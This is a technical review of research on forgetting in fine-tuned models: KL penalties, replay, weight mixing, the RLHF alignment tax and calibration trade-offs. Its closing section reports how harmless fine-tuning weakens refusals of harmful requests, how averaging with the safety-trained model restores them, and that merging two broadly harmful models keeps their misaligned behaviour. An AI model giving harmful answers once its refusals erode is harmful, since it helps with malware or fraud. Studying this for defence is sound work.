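To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a problem small enough to run thousands of times. They pre-trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. On the digits, the network only had to get parity right, so any even number counted as correct for an even digit. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Each method produced about 500 models, counting checkpoints, with learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.001. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of each quantity explained.

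| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π_θ) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π_θ‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the old task | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Models trained with different methods fell on the same curve, including two supervised versions trained on different arbitrary labels. For the language models, the corresponding R² was 0.71.

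The Fisher-weighted change was a weak predictor, even though for small steps it is proportional to the divergence on the old task, which one would expect to be the best predictor. Either the weights moved too far for this approximation to hold, or the estimate of the Fisher matrix was poor. A developer who wants to track divergence should probably compute it directly.

The density-ratio bound cannot explain the strong result for KL. Every image had an extra input, set to +1 for digits and −1 for clothing, so no clothing input could appear among the digits and W was infinite. Forgetting must have tracked the divergence because the two tasks share weights, so the relationship is empirical and could fail elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism.

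Their evidence goes beyond correlation. For each digit, they took the pre-trained model's probabilities, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. So the trade-off depended on which answers the model learned to give rather than on the training algorithm.

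Suppose π₀ gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two are correct. Rescaling the correct answers' probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2, and a model with this distribution has a KL(π_θ‖π₀) of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Labels that always use the second answer are equally correct, but a model that learns them has a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the rescaled distribution is the closest to π₀ of all distributions that are always right. They also prove that, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest model that is always right.

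The proof also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence needed to learn a task. A model that always answers correctly must have a divergence from π₀ of at least minus the logarithm of the probability that π₀ gave to correct answers. This bound is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was 1%. Whatever the algorithm, teaching a model a fact to which it gave low probability therefore requires a larger divergence than teaching it to choose among answers it already gives.

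### Documents that contradict what the model knows

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested a KL penalty on the task of updating a model's knowledge from documents. They fine-tuned four language models on two collections. KUP has 5,000 invented news-style passages that change facts about the world, and BioASQ has 3,226 biomedical documents. Of the seven benchmarks used to measure forgetting, only those for instruction-following, mathematics and coding showed consistent losses. Post-training had also improved these three abilities the most.

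They first checked whether the divergence on the training documents predicted forgetting. For two of the four models, they correlated that divergence with the losses in instruction-following and mathematics, using six fine-tuned versions for each collection.

| Model | Documents | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
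| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On KUP, larger divergence went with more forgetting, while on BioASQ it more often went with less. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and all of these are well below that. BioASQ also caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention the small samples. Their results don't confirm the earlier finding, but they don't really contradict it either.

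Their test of the penalty itself is more useful. They fine-tuned each model on KUP with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.1). The next table converts their scores into the two fractions that define the rate of exchange. The gain fraction uses accuracy on questions about the new facts, and the harm fraction uses the mean score on the three affected benchmarks.

| Model | Harm undone by the penalty | Gain given up |
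|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | 9% |

The penalty's benefit outweighed its drawback for the first two models and equaled it for the third, while the fourth did worse on both measures. On BioASQ, the penalty undid most of the harm for the larger Qwen 2.5 model but increased it for the smaller one and for Llama. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, which is fair, although on KUP it nearly did so for one model.

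Lowering the learning rate, without any penalty, was simpler and worked better. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, it undid 89% of the harm and lost 18% of the gain. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the lower rate by checking the same benchmarks, which biases the result somewhat in its favour, but the result still suggests that the ordinary baseline's learning rate was too high. In the main comparison, every method used the learning rate that gave the best scores on the new facts.

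Their own method uses KL divergence differently. A frozen copy of the starting model predicts the next sentence of a document from its beginning. The model in training must match those predictions without being given the beginning, so it has to absorb whatever in that text was useful. Because the target is the starting model's predictions with the text rather than without it, learning a fact no longer conflicts with staying close to π₀. On KUP, this raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy to 44.2%, compared with 40.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and avoided 78% of the harm.

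### A penalty combined with replayed text

The most favourable results come from easier tasks. Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, using 1,000 training examples per task. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains added ones, here less than half a percent of the total. With LoRA, the penalty needs no second copy of the model in memory, because switching off the added weights recovers π₀.

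Riemer and colleagues also tried replay, which mixes old training data into the new. Companies rarely publish their pre-training data, so the experiment used a public collection of web text instead. In the table, the gain is the rise in BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference answer, and the harm is the mean fall on the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used. Each row averages over the four model sizes.

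| Web texts per training example | β | Gain (points) | Harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Without replay, a KL penalty with β = 0.01 undid 92% of the harm but gave up 28% of the gain. A weaker penalty with three web texts per example undid 87% of the harm and kept all of the gain, but needed about four times the training compute. The slightly higher gain at β = 0.001 suggests that a weak penalty can also reduce overfitting. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, likewise found that a KL penalty improved accuracy on the new subject by 2.7 points.

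These numbers don't fit the case in which the penalty equals a mix. In that case, β = 0.01 corresponds to α = 0.99 and should have had almost no effect on either column, and β = 0.1 should have reduced the gain by 1%, but it reduced it by 72%. Either the task loss curves far less than the divergence in the directions that matter, or the training code weights the two terms unequally, for instance by summing one over tokens and averaging the other. In either case, β can't be converted into a mixing coefficient.

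The density-ratio bound gives one reason why replay helps. With one web text per training example, web text makes up half of the data, so W for web text is at most 2. With three web texts per example, W is at most 1.33. If the penalty also covers the replayed text, as it would if the code treats that text as extra examples, a low average divergence implies a low divergence on web text too. This is only a partial explanation, because the benchmarks consist of questions, not web pages. Replay also lowered the harm without any penalty, through training on general text alone.

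The harm without any remedy is suspiciously large, however. After fine-tuning on a thousand examples, the 14-billion-weight model scored below the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model. Riemer and colleagues used one learning rate for all runs, chosen from preliminary tests on the 3-billion-weight model. The results on KUP showed that a lower rate can remove much of the harm without a penalty, so part of the benefit in the table may come from compensating for a rate that was too high.

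### Long reasoning on Qwen3-8B

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, report the least favourable result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on worked solutions by other models to problems in science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table shows accuracy on the new subject and the mean score on five general benchmarks.

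| Subject | New subject: before | After | General benchmarks: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 55.5% |
| Finance | 70.5% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 23.7% |
| Pathology | 78.3% | 80.4% | 81.0% | 34.7% |
| Medicine | 74.8% | 72.9% | 81.0% | 36.3% |

Outside science, fine-tuning cut the general score by more than half and raised the score on the fine-tuning task by about two points or not at all. Some of this drop probably came from models losing the required output format more than from losing knowledge. The pathology and medicine models scored below 1% on a coding test, and Chavan and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models often stopped writing code that would run.

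They then added the usual penalty, KL(π_θ‖π₀), during fine-tuning. A weak penalty didn't stop the forgetting, and a strong one held back learning without preserving the old abilities. The strong penalty's failure is strange because a strong enough penalty should return the model to π₀, at least on the inputs it covers. Old abilities could still suffer if the penalty kept the outputs on the training data almost unchanged but let the weights drift in directions that change the outputs on other data, which is the case f = 0 in the earlier formula.

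They also tested a method that uses a KL term to repair a model after fine-tuning. In science, it undid 58% of the harm from fine-tuning but also 53% of the gain. In finance, it undid none of the harm.

Their own method restricts the weights directly. For each weight matrix, it ranks directions by how strongly the matrix acts in them and blocks any update that touches the top 99%. After five passes through the science data, this model scored 85.4% on science and 80.1% on the general benchmarks, against 76.1% and 47.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also stayed two to four times closer to π₀, measured as KL(π₀‖π_θ) on Wikipedia text. The model that stayed closer to the pre-trained model on general text thus kept more of its general abilities, even though the KL penalty during fine-tuning had not preserved them.

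The restricted models also merged better. Chavan and colleagues added the task vectors for science, medicine and finance at full strength, without tuning the coefficients. When they merged two restricted models, accuracy stayed close to that of the individual specialists. Ordinary models interfered strongly with each other when merged in pairs, and more so when all three were merged. They tested these merges only on the merged subjects.

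### Whether the results conflict

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because using KL divergence to predict forgetting is different from using a KL penalty to prevent it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence after training and did not claim that a penalty on supervised data would control it well. Their best results came from choosing better answers to train on. The later studies kept the given answers and added a penalty, so fitting those answers conflicted with staying close to the pre-trained model.

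The tasks differ in how severe that conflict is. For the writing tasks of Riemer and colleagues, the starting model's answers already had a BERTScore of about 81, so a model could improve while staying close to π₀. In KUP, models must learn answers that the starting models treated as wrong. Initial accuracy was 15 to 26% on four-way questions, where guessing gives 25%. Learning the task therefore requires a much larger minimum KL, and a penalty that prevents forgetting must also prevent this learning. The long solutions on which Chavan and colleagues trained probably fall in between, since the model could already solve most of the problems but reasoned in a different style.

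The values of β are not comparable between the two studies either. At β = 0.1, Riemer and colleagues' model hardly learned, while Padmanabhan and colleagues' models learned 60 to 97% as much as they did without a penalty. One study trained a few added weights on short answers, and the other trained all the weights on whole documents. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested only one β, so their results can't rule out that another value would have worked.

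The more fundamental problem is that supervised fine-tuning usually computes the penalty at each token given the preceding training text. In use, a model continues its own text, and after a few unusual tokens it may be in a context that the training text never contained. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own text, so it trains on the contexts that the model will meet. This gap could be large for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, which would explain why the penalty did worst on Qwen3-8B, but no experiment has isolated this cause.

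Riemer and colleagues found a range of β that removed most forgetting even without replay, but Chavan and colleagues found no such range. The two experiments differ in task, answer length and number of trained weights, and Chavan and colleagues did not combine their penalty with replay. Running the Qwen3-8B experiment with the penalty computed on general text, or on the model's own answers to general questions, would show whether the failure came from the penalty itself or from its inputs.

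None of the four studies reports how its penalized models compare with a plain mix of the fine-tuned and starting weights. The quadratic formulas predict that such a mix should do as well as a KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data and worse than one computed on the right OOD data.

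## Language models mixed with their earlier versions: post-training gains against lost abilities

A chat model is a pre-trained language model trained further to answer people, so its developer always has an earlier version to mix it with. Mixing the two recovers abilities that the further training weakened, and in an early comparison it lost less of what that training had gained than a KL penalty did. The size of the loss depends heavily on what the developer measures. In models released in 2024 and 2025, an even mix usually beat both versions on a hard multiple-choice test but lost about half or more of the improvement in following instructions.

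### Post-training and the alignment tax

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests paired with good answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts which ones people prefer. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), so an answer that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a KL penalty for diverging from the instruction-tuned model.

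The alignment tax is the decline in a model's other abilities during post-training. OpenAI reported such declines in 2022 when it developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The alignment tax is the same thing as forgetting, and the rate of exchange applies as before, with reward or instruction-following replacing the loss on the fine-tuning task. In studies of RLHF alone, θ₀ is the instruction-tuned model from which RLHF started.

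### Mixing compared with other remedies

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues compared mixing with most of the known remedies for forgetting. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pre-training data, and instruction-tuned it before applying RLHF. In their main RLHF method, they generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts with the model, trained it on the highest-scoring answer to each, and repeated this for ten rounds. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

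They compared the mix (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ with five alternatives that need no old data:

- stopping RLHF early
- an L1 penalty on the distance from θ₀
- an L2 penalty on the same distance
- LoRA
- a penalty on the squared difference between the two models' output probabilities.

Each method gives a curve of reward against retained ability as its setting varies. The curve for mixing lay above nearly all the others. This agrees with the result for CLIP, where no L2 penalty reached the mixing curve.

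Mixing also beat replaying pre-training data on common sense and translation, though not on reading comprehension. The largest replay sample was four times the size of the RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that even this was too small a share of the 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens to cover every ability. They put the share at 0.03%, but by their own figures it was about 0.13%.

Lin and colleagues also compared mixing with a KL penalty, which none of the four studies of KL penalties described earlier did. They trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting, but mixing gave a much better trade-off. Under the quadratic formulas, the two methods tie when the penalty and the training objective have the same curvature, so either the curvatures differed or training never reached the penalized optimum.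 There is some reason to suspect that training fell short, because they report that PPO often collapsed, and that with penalties below 0.05 it did so before reaching its highest reward.

### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues then divided the network's 26 layers into input, middle and output parts, and mixed one part at a time while leaving the rest at the post-RLHF weights. Mixing only the input layers raised both the reward and the scores on the old abilities. They found the same pattern with PPO and with DPO, a method that trains on human preferences without a separate reward model.

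Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model. Two classifiers each use n features, s of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. A classifier's accuracy rises with (1 − p)√n. When both tasks have the same possible answers, averaging multiplies that quantity by √(2n/(n + s)), which is 1 if the classifiers share every feature and 1.41 if they share none. When the tasks have no answers in common, averaging changes nothing. Lin and colleagues argue, only by analogy, that averaging should help most in the early layers, which represent words, because tasks look more alike there. Averaging never makes either task worse in the simplified model, so the model can't explain the trade-off they observed when they mixed whole networks.

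Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) applies this observation by giving the three parts of the network separate ratios α₁, α₂ and α₃, with their mean fixed at α. It is designed to find the combination with the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, HMA samples answers from the post-RLHF model, keeps some of the highest-scoring ones, and adjusts the ratios to make those answers more likely. HMA improved on averaging with a single ratio for all three training methods. Dividing the network into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

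The team also used AdaMerging to tune a separate ratio for every layer on labelled reading-comprehension examples. The resulting model did poorly on common sense, so protecting one ability with its own data doesn't necessarily protect another.

Lin and colleagues used two larger public models to compare HMA at α = 0.2 with the unmixed post-RLHF model. The win rate is the share of a model's answers that GPT-4 judged better than those of a GPT-4 model.

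| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3% | 36.6 |
| With HMA | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6% | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3% | 38.1 |
| With HMA | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4% | 38.7 |

Every score improved slightly. The table omits the pre-RLHF models, so it doesn't show how much of the lost ability HMA restored.

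Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. In their formula, α is the share of the post-RLHF model, so the mix would be four fifths old model. Under the earlier quadratic assumptions, that mix would keep only 36% of the gain in reward, which doesn't fit their claim. If 0.2 were instead the share of the old model, the mix would keep 96%. A developer who wants to follow the advice should try both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8.

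Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, found that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests also fell late in instruction tuning. They split the data into portions, trained a model on each and merged the models. The merged model did better than several methods based on data selection or penalties. Choi and Kim later refined this idea by grouping data according to conflicts between gradients.

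### Rewarded Soups and WARP

RLHF can also produce several models from the same starting model. *Rewarded Soups* (2023) proposed training one copy for each of several rewards, then averaging the copies' weights. A developer with one copy trained for helpfulness and another for brevity could adjust the balance between the two by changing the averaging coefficients, without further training. The average leaves out the earlier model's weights, θ₀, so the method isn't designed to reverse forgetting.

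WARP adds the old model back in. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined three kinds of merging in one procedure and tested it on Google's Gemma 7B. Every run maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π_θ‖π_anchor),

where the anchor is normally the fixed starting model. Each round of WARP has three stages.

WARP's anchor is an exponential moving average of the model's weights, the method that matched mixing in the CLIP experiments. Each training step gives the current weights a 1% share of the average, so the starting model's direct share falls to 37% after 100 steps and is practically zero by the end of a 9,000-step run. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes more than how far it ends up from the starting model.

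**Spherical merging.** WARP trains two or more models separately, varying only the order of the prompts, and merges their task vectors along an arc instead of a straight line. For two vectors at angle Ω, an equal merge is

θ₀ + [sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω] · (τ₁ + τ₂).

Ramé and colleagues found that the task vectors were nearly at right angles, even though the models had trained for the same reward. At right angles, each coefficient is 0.71. Combining the task vectors (4, 2) and (−2, 4) from the background section with these coefficients gives (1.41, 4.24), which is as long as either of them. Their plain average, (1, 3), is 29% shorter. Because the coefficients sum to 1.41 rather than 1, the result isn't strictly a weight average, and the Jensen bound doesn't cover it.

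WARP moves the merged model back toward the starting model, θ₀, by mixing the two, with η as the merged model's share. The next round usually starts from the mix with η = 0.3.

Spherical merging gave higher rewards than either ingredient or plain averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence. One possible reason is that each task vector consists of a small change common to both runs and a larger random part. Plain averaging keeps the common change at its original size and shrinks the random part. Spherical merging enlarges the common change by 41% and keeps the random part about the same length.

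### Reward against KL divergence

Ramé and colleagues measured forgetting by the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model. Without a penalty, the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01, though only differences between these scores matter. With the moving anchor and β = 0.1, the reward rose further, and at any given divergence it was at least as high as with a fixed anchor.

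Moving back toward θ₀ then gave higher rewards at a given divergence than stopping training early. This may be because the KL divergence is roughly proportional to η² for small steps. At η = 0.3, only 9% of the divergence remains, but 51% of the gain in reward does if the reward is quadratic along the line and highest at the merged model. Training for longer and then choosing a smaller η worked better than training for less time, even at low divergence. Merging up to five models further improved the curve of reward against divergence.

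A model that maximized the reward minus β times its divergence from θ₀ would have the highest reward possible at that divergence, as with a KL penalty computed on the right OOD data. WARP can therefore beat training with a fixed anchor only if that training stops short of the maximum. Curves of reward against divergence can show that WARP finds better weights, which is useful, but they can't show that the usual penalty is the wrong objective.

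Repeating the WARP procedure improved results for three rounds. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, scores could range from −1.5 to 1.5. A single run with a moving anchor scored 0.07, one round of WARP 0.13, and three rounds 0.18. The fourth and fifth rounds scored 0.16 and 0.17. Three rounds with two models each took 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 steps of a single run.

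Ramé and colleagues also compared WARP with Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 chat model. WARP scored 66.8% to Gemma's 55.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, and 57.6% to 56.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. These scores don't measure the alignment tax, because the comparison leaves out the model WARP started from. The two chat models may also differ in ways other than merging. A low divergence on conversational prompts doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive either, as the density-ratio bound showed.

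### Moving the reference model

Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, also replace the fixed reference in the KL penalty, using an average of several models' weights instead. They argue that a frozen reference confines training to a narrow region of weight space. Their method, SALSA, beat ordinary PPO on Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

The earlier quadratic formulas show what moving the reference does. Suppose the training objective has curvature h in some direction, the KL divergence has curvature f, and the reference lies a fraction c of the way from θ₀ to the unpenalized optimum. The solution then keeps a share

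(h + βcf) / (h + βf)

of the full change in that direction. With β = 1 and equal curvatures, a reference halfway along raises the share from 50% to 75%. Lowering β to ⅓ with the old reference would do the same.

The two methods differ where the KL divergence is much more sensitive than the reward. If f is ten times h, the fixed reference keeps 9% of the change and the halfway reference keeps 55%. The halfway reference thus allows large changes in behaviour that bring little reward. Under this model, it should cause more forgetting for a given reward, and any benefit has to come from easier training. SALSA's published gains are in reward and conversation quality, so they don't test this prediction.

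### Accuracy and calibration in released models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, extended the alignment tax to include lost calibration as well as lost abilities. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% should be right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping answers by confidence, taking the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences weighted by group size. If a model gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.30.

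Hu and colleagues mixed the released base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, where λ is the tuned version's share of the mix. Tuning here includes all of a developer's post-training. For most of the models, it had barely changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test, but it had made them far too confident. The table shows results for mixes of Gemma-3 12B, from the base model to the tuned one. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as writing at least 400 words, and the last column covers the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

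| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

On MMLU-Pro, the intermediate mixes score higher than both of the models being mixed, as with CLIP on shifted images. A parabola through the accuracies at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 fits well. It peaks at 44.2% at λ = 0.39, and the measured peak is 44.3% at λ = 0.4.

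These mixes follow an arc between the full weights of the two models. Mixing along a straight line instead gave almost the same results on MMLU-Pro, with 44.0% at λ = 0.5. This is unsurprising because Ramé and colleagues found that the full weights of related models point in nearly the same direction, which makes the arc almost straight.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the most striking result is on GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science. The mixed model at λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, close to the base model's 0.058 and far below the tuned model's 0.320. The gain in accuracy over the base model is small. The percentages fit a test of 1,192 questions, which would make the gain 18 more correct answers, and each score has a sampling error of over one percentage point.

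Mixing helped with open-ended tasks too. Tuned models tend to give the same answer repeatedly, but mixes of the base and tuned Gemma-3 12B models gave more varied answers that were still useful. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers to survey questions and similar tasks, the best mix scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

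Hu and colleagues report that the benefits of mixing grow with model size. For Gemma-3 on MMLU-Pro, the best mix beat the tuned model by about one point at 4 billion weights and by more than four at 12 and 27 billion. The pattern is less regular for Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion-weight model gained 5.1 points and the 7-billion-weight model 2.8. The gains for the larger Gemma models are smaller when measured against the better of the two models being mixed, at 1.9 points for 12 billion weights and 2.5 for 27 billion.

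### The cost in instruction-following

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not show what a model loses through mixing. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of the IFEval gain that a mix keeps and the share of the added MMLU-Pro calibration error that it removes.

| Model | IFEval gain kept, λ = 0.5 | Calibration harm undone, λ = 0.5 | IFEval gain kept, λ = 0.9 | Calibration harm undone, λ = 0.9 |
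|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 29% | 60% | 81% | 19% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 49% | 53% | 98% | 20% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 52% | 59% | 95% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 79% | 21% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50% | 82% | 74% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 78% | 65% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24% | 108% | 48% | 96% |

Switching between the two models at random would keep 50% of the IFEval gain at λ = 0.5 and 90% at λ = 0.9. No mix clearly beats random switching at 0.5, and only those of the two largest Gemma models beat it at 0.9. The quadratic formula predicts that a mix keeps 75% and 99% of the gain at these settings. For Llama at λ = 0.7, the setting with the best GPQA score, the mix scored 28.8% on IFEval, while random switching would have scored 53.4%. The accuracy version of the Jensen bound therefore fails badly for these language models, although it held for CLIP on all six ImageNet test sets.

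IFEval's scoring may be partly responsible, because an answer that misses a single requirement counts as wrong. A model that has half learned a format therefore gets no credit. Mixing can also weaken learned refusals, which IFEval doesn't test.

The larger Gemma models still offer a good tradeoff when the average is weighted mostly toward the tuned model. For the 27-billion-weight model, λ = 0.8 loses 8% of the IFEval gain, removes 38% of the calibration error that tuning added, and scores 50.6% on MMLU-Pro, higher than either of the two models being averaged.

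### A suspicious jump at the tuned end

Some of the improvement in calibration may not come from mixing. For Llama on GPQA, calibration error is 0.071 at λ = 0.8, 0.080 at 0.9 and 0.320 at 1, the released model. For Gemma-3 12B, it rises by 0.048 between 0.8 and 0.9, by 0.126 between 0.9 and 1, and by only 0.025 between 1 and 1.1. The weights change by equal steps, so a jump at λ = 1 suggests that something else changed there too, such as the prompt format.

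Another IFEval result is odd. For Qwen2.5 7B at λ = 0.4, linear mixing scored 27.0% and mixing along an arc scored 44.9%, although the two mixes scored nearly the same on everything else. Testing λ = 0.99 with identical settings would show whether the jump is real.

Temperature scaling, an obvious alternative for calibration, divides a model's scores by a constant chosen on labelled data. This changes the model's confidence but not its top answers, so instruction-following can stay as it was. Hu and colleagues point out that temperature scaling can't raise accuracy and needs labelled data for each task, and they argue that it can't improve the quality of open-ended answers. They don't report how well it would calibrate the tuned models, so their results don't show whether mixing is worth its drawbacks for someone who wants only better calibration.

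### Going beyond the tuned model

Exaggerating the effects of post-training made Gemma-3 12B worse. Hu and colleagues added its task vector at more than full strength:

| λ | IFEval | Share of gain kept | Quadratic prediction | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75.4% | 97% | 99% | 55.1% | 38.4% |
| 1.5 | 58.8% | 68% | 75% | 33.9% | 29.5% |
| 1.8 | 32.5% | 23% | 36% | 2.4% | 17.8% |
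| 2 | 10.3% | −16% | 0% | 0.6% | 11.6% |

The quadratic formula predicts the decline in IFEval scores fairly well up to λ = 1.5, but underestimates it beyond that. At λ = 2, the model scored below the base model on all three tests, and close to chance on MMLU-Pro.

### What released models cannot show

The developers of these models haven't published their full training data, so which benchmarks are out-of-distribution is partly a guess. Post-training raised Gemma-3 12B from 16% to 56% on hard mathematics problems, so the training probably included similar problems. Mathematics therefore counts as a post-training gain, and the even mix lost about a third of that gain. MMLU-Pro is harder to classify. If post-training included similar questions, the mix may be more accurate because it corrected overfitting more than because it recovered forgotten knowledge. Lin and colleagues' results are easier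 to interpret because they ran their own RLHF on a model with public pre-training data, but that model is small and old.

Hu and colleagues identified the best λ for a benchmark from its own test scores, which favours mixing. At λ = 0.5, which they suggest as a default, the mix beat both parents for six of seven models on MMLU-Pro but for only four of seven on GPQA. The Llama-3.1-8B mix scored 31.1% on GPQA at this setting, slightly below its base model, so it beats both parents only at a different λ.

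## Safety behaviour after merging: refusals and misalignment nobody trained for

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even when the new data are harmless. Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the safety-trained model it started from restores many of those refusals, often without hurting performance on the new task. But averaging doesn't remove a harmful tendency that all the merged models share. In the most detailed test so far, merging two broadly harmful models produced one that kept at least 83% of the expected harmful behaviour, while an even mix with a harmless model kept about 1%.

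### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

During post-training, chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests. Data for a later fine-tuning task rarely include such requests, so refusing them is an OOD ability, like ImageNet accuracy for a model fine-tuned on traffic signs. In this section, θ₀ is the safety-trained chat model from which fine-tuning starts.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless tasks with LoRA, then mixed each result with its starting model as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. They tested safety with 330 harmful instructions on subjects such as malware and fraud, and used a separate classifier to judge the answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs:

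| Fine-tuning task | Task score: θ₀ | Fine-tuned | Mix | Harmful answers: θ₀ | Fine-tuned | Mix | Harm undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 54% |
| Medical advice | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 92% |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 71% |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 45% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations between patients and doctors did the most damage. The merged model was safer than the fine-tuned model on all four tasks and also better at the tasks. Across all three chat models, it scored higher on the task in nine of twelve cases and gave fewer harmful answers in ten. Merging also restored most of the instruction-following that Llama had lost.

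The starting model limits what mixing can repair. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the instructions before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on tool use happened to lower this to 8.1%, and mixing then raised it to 9.4%.

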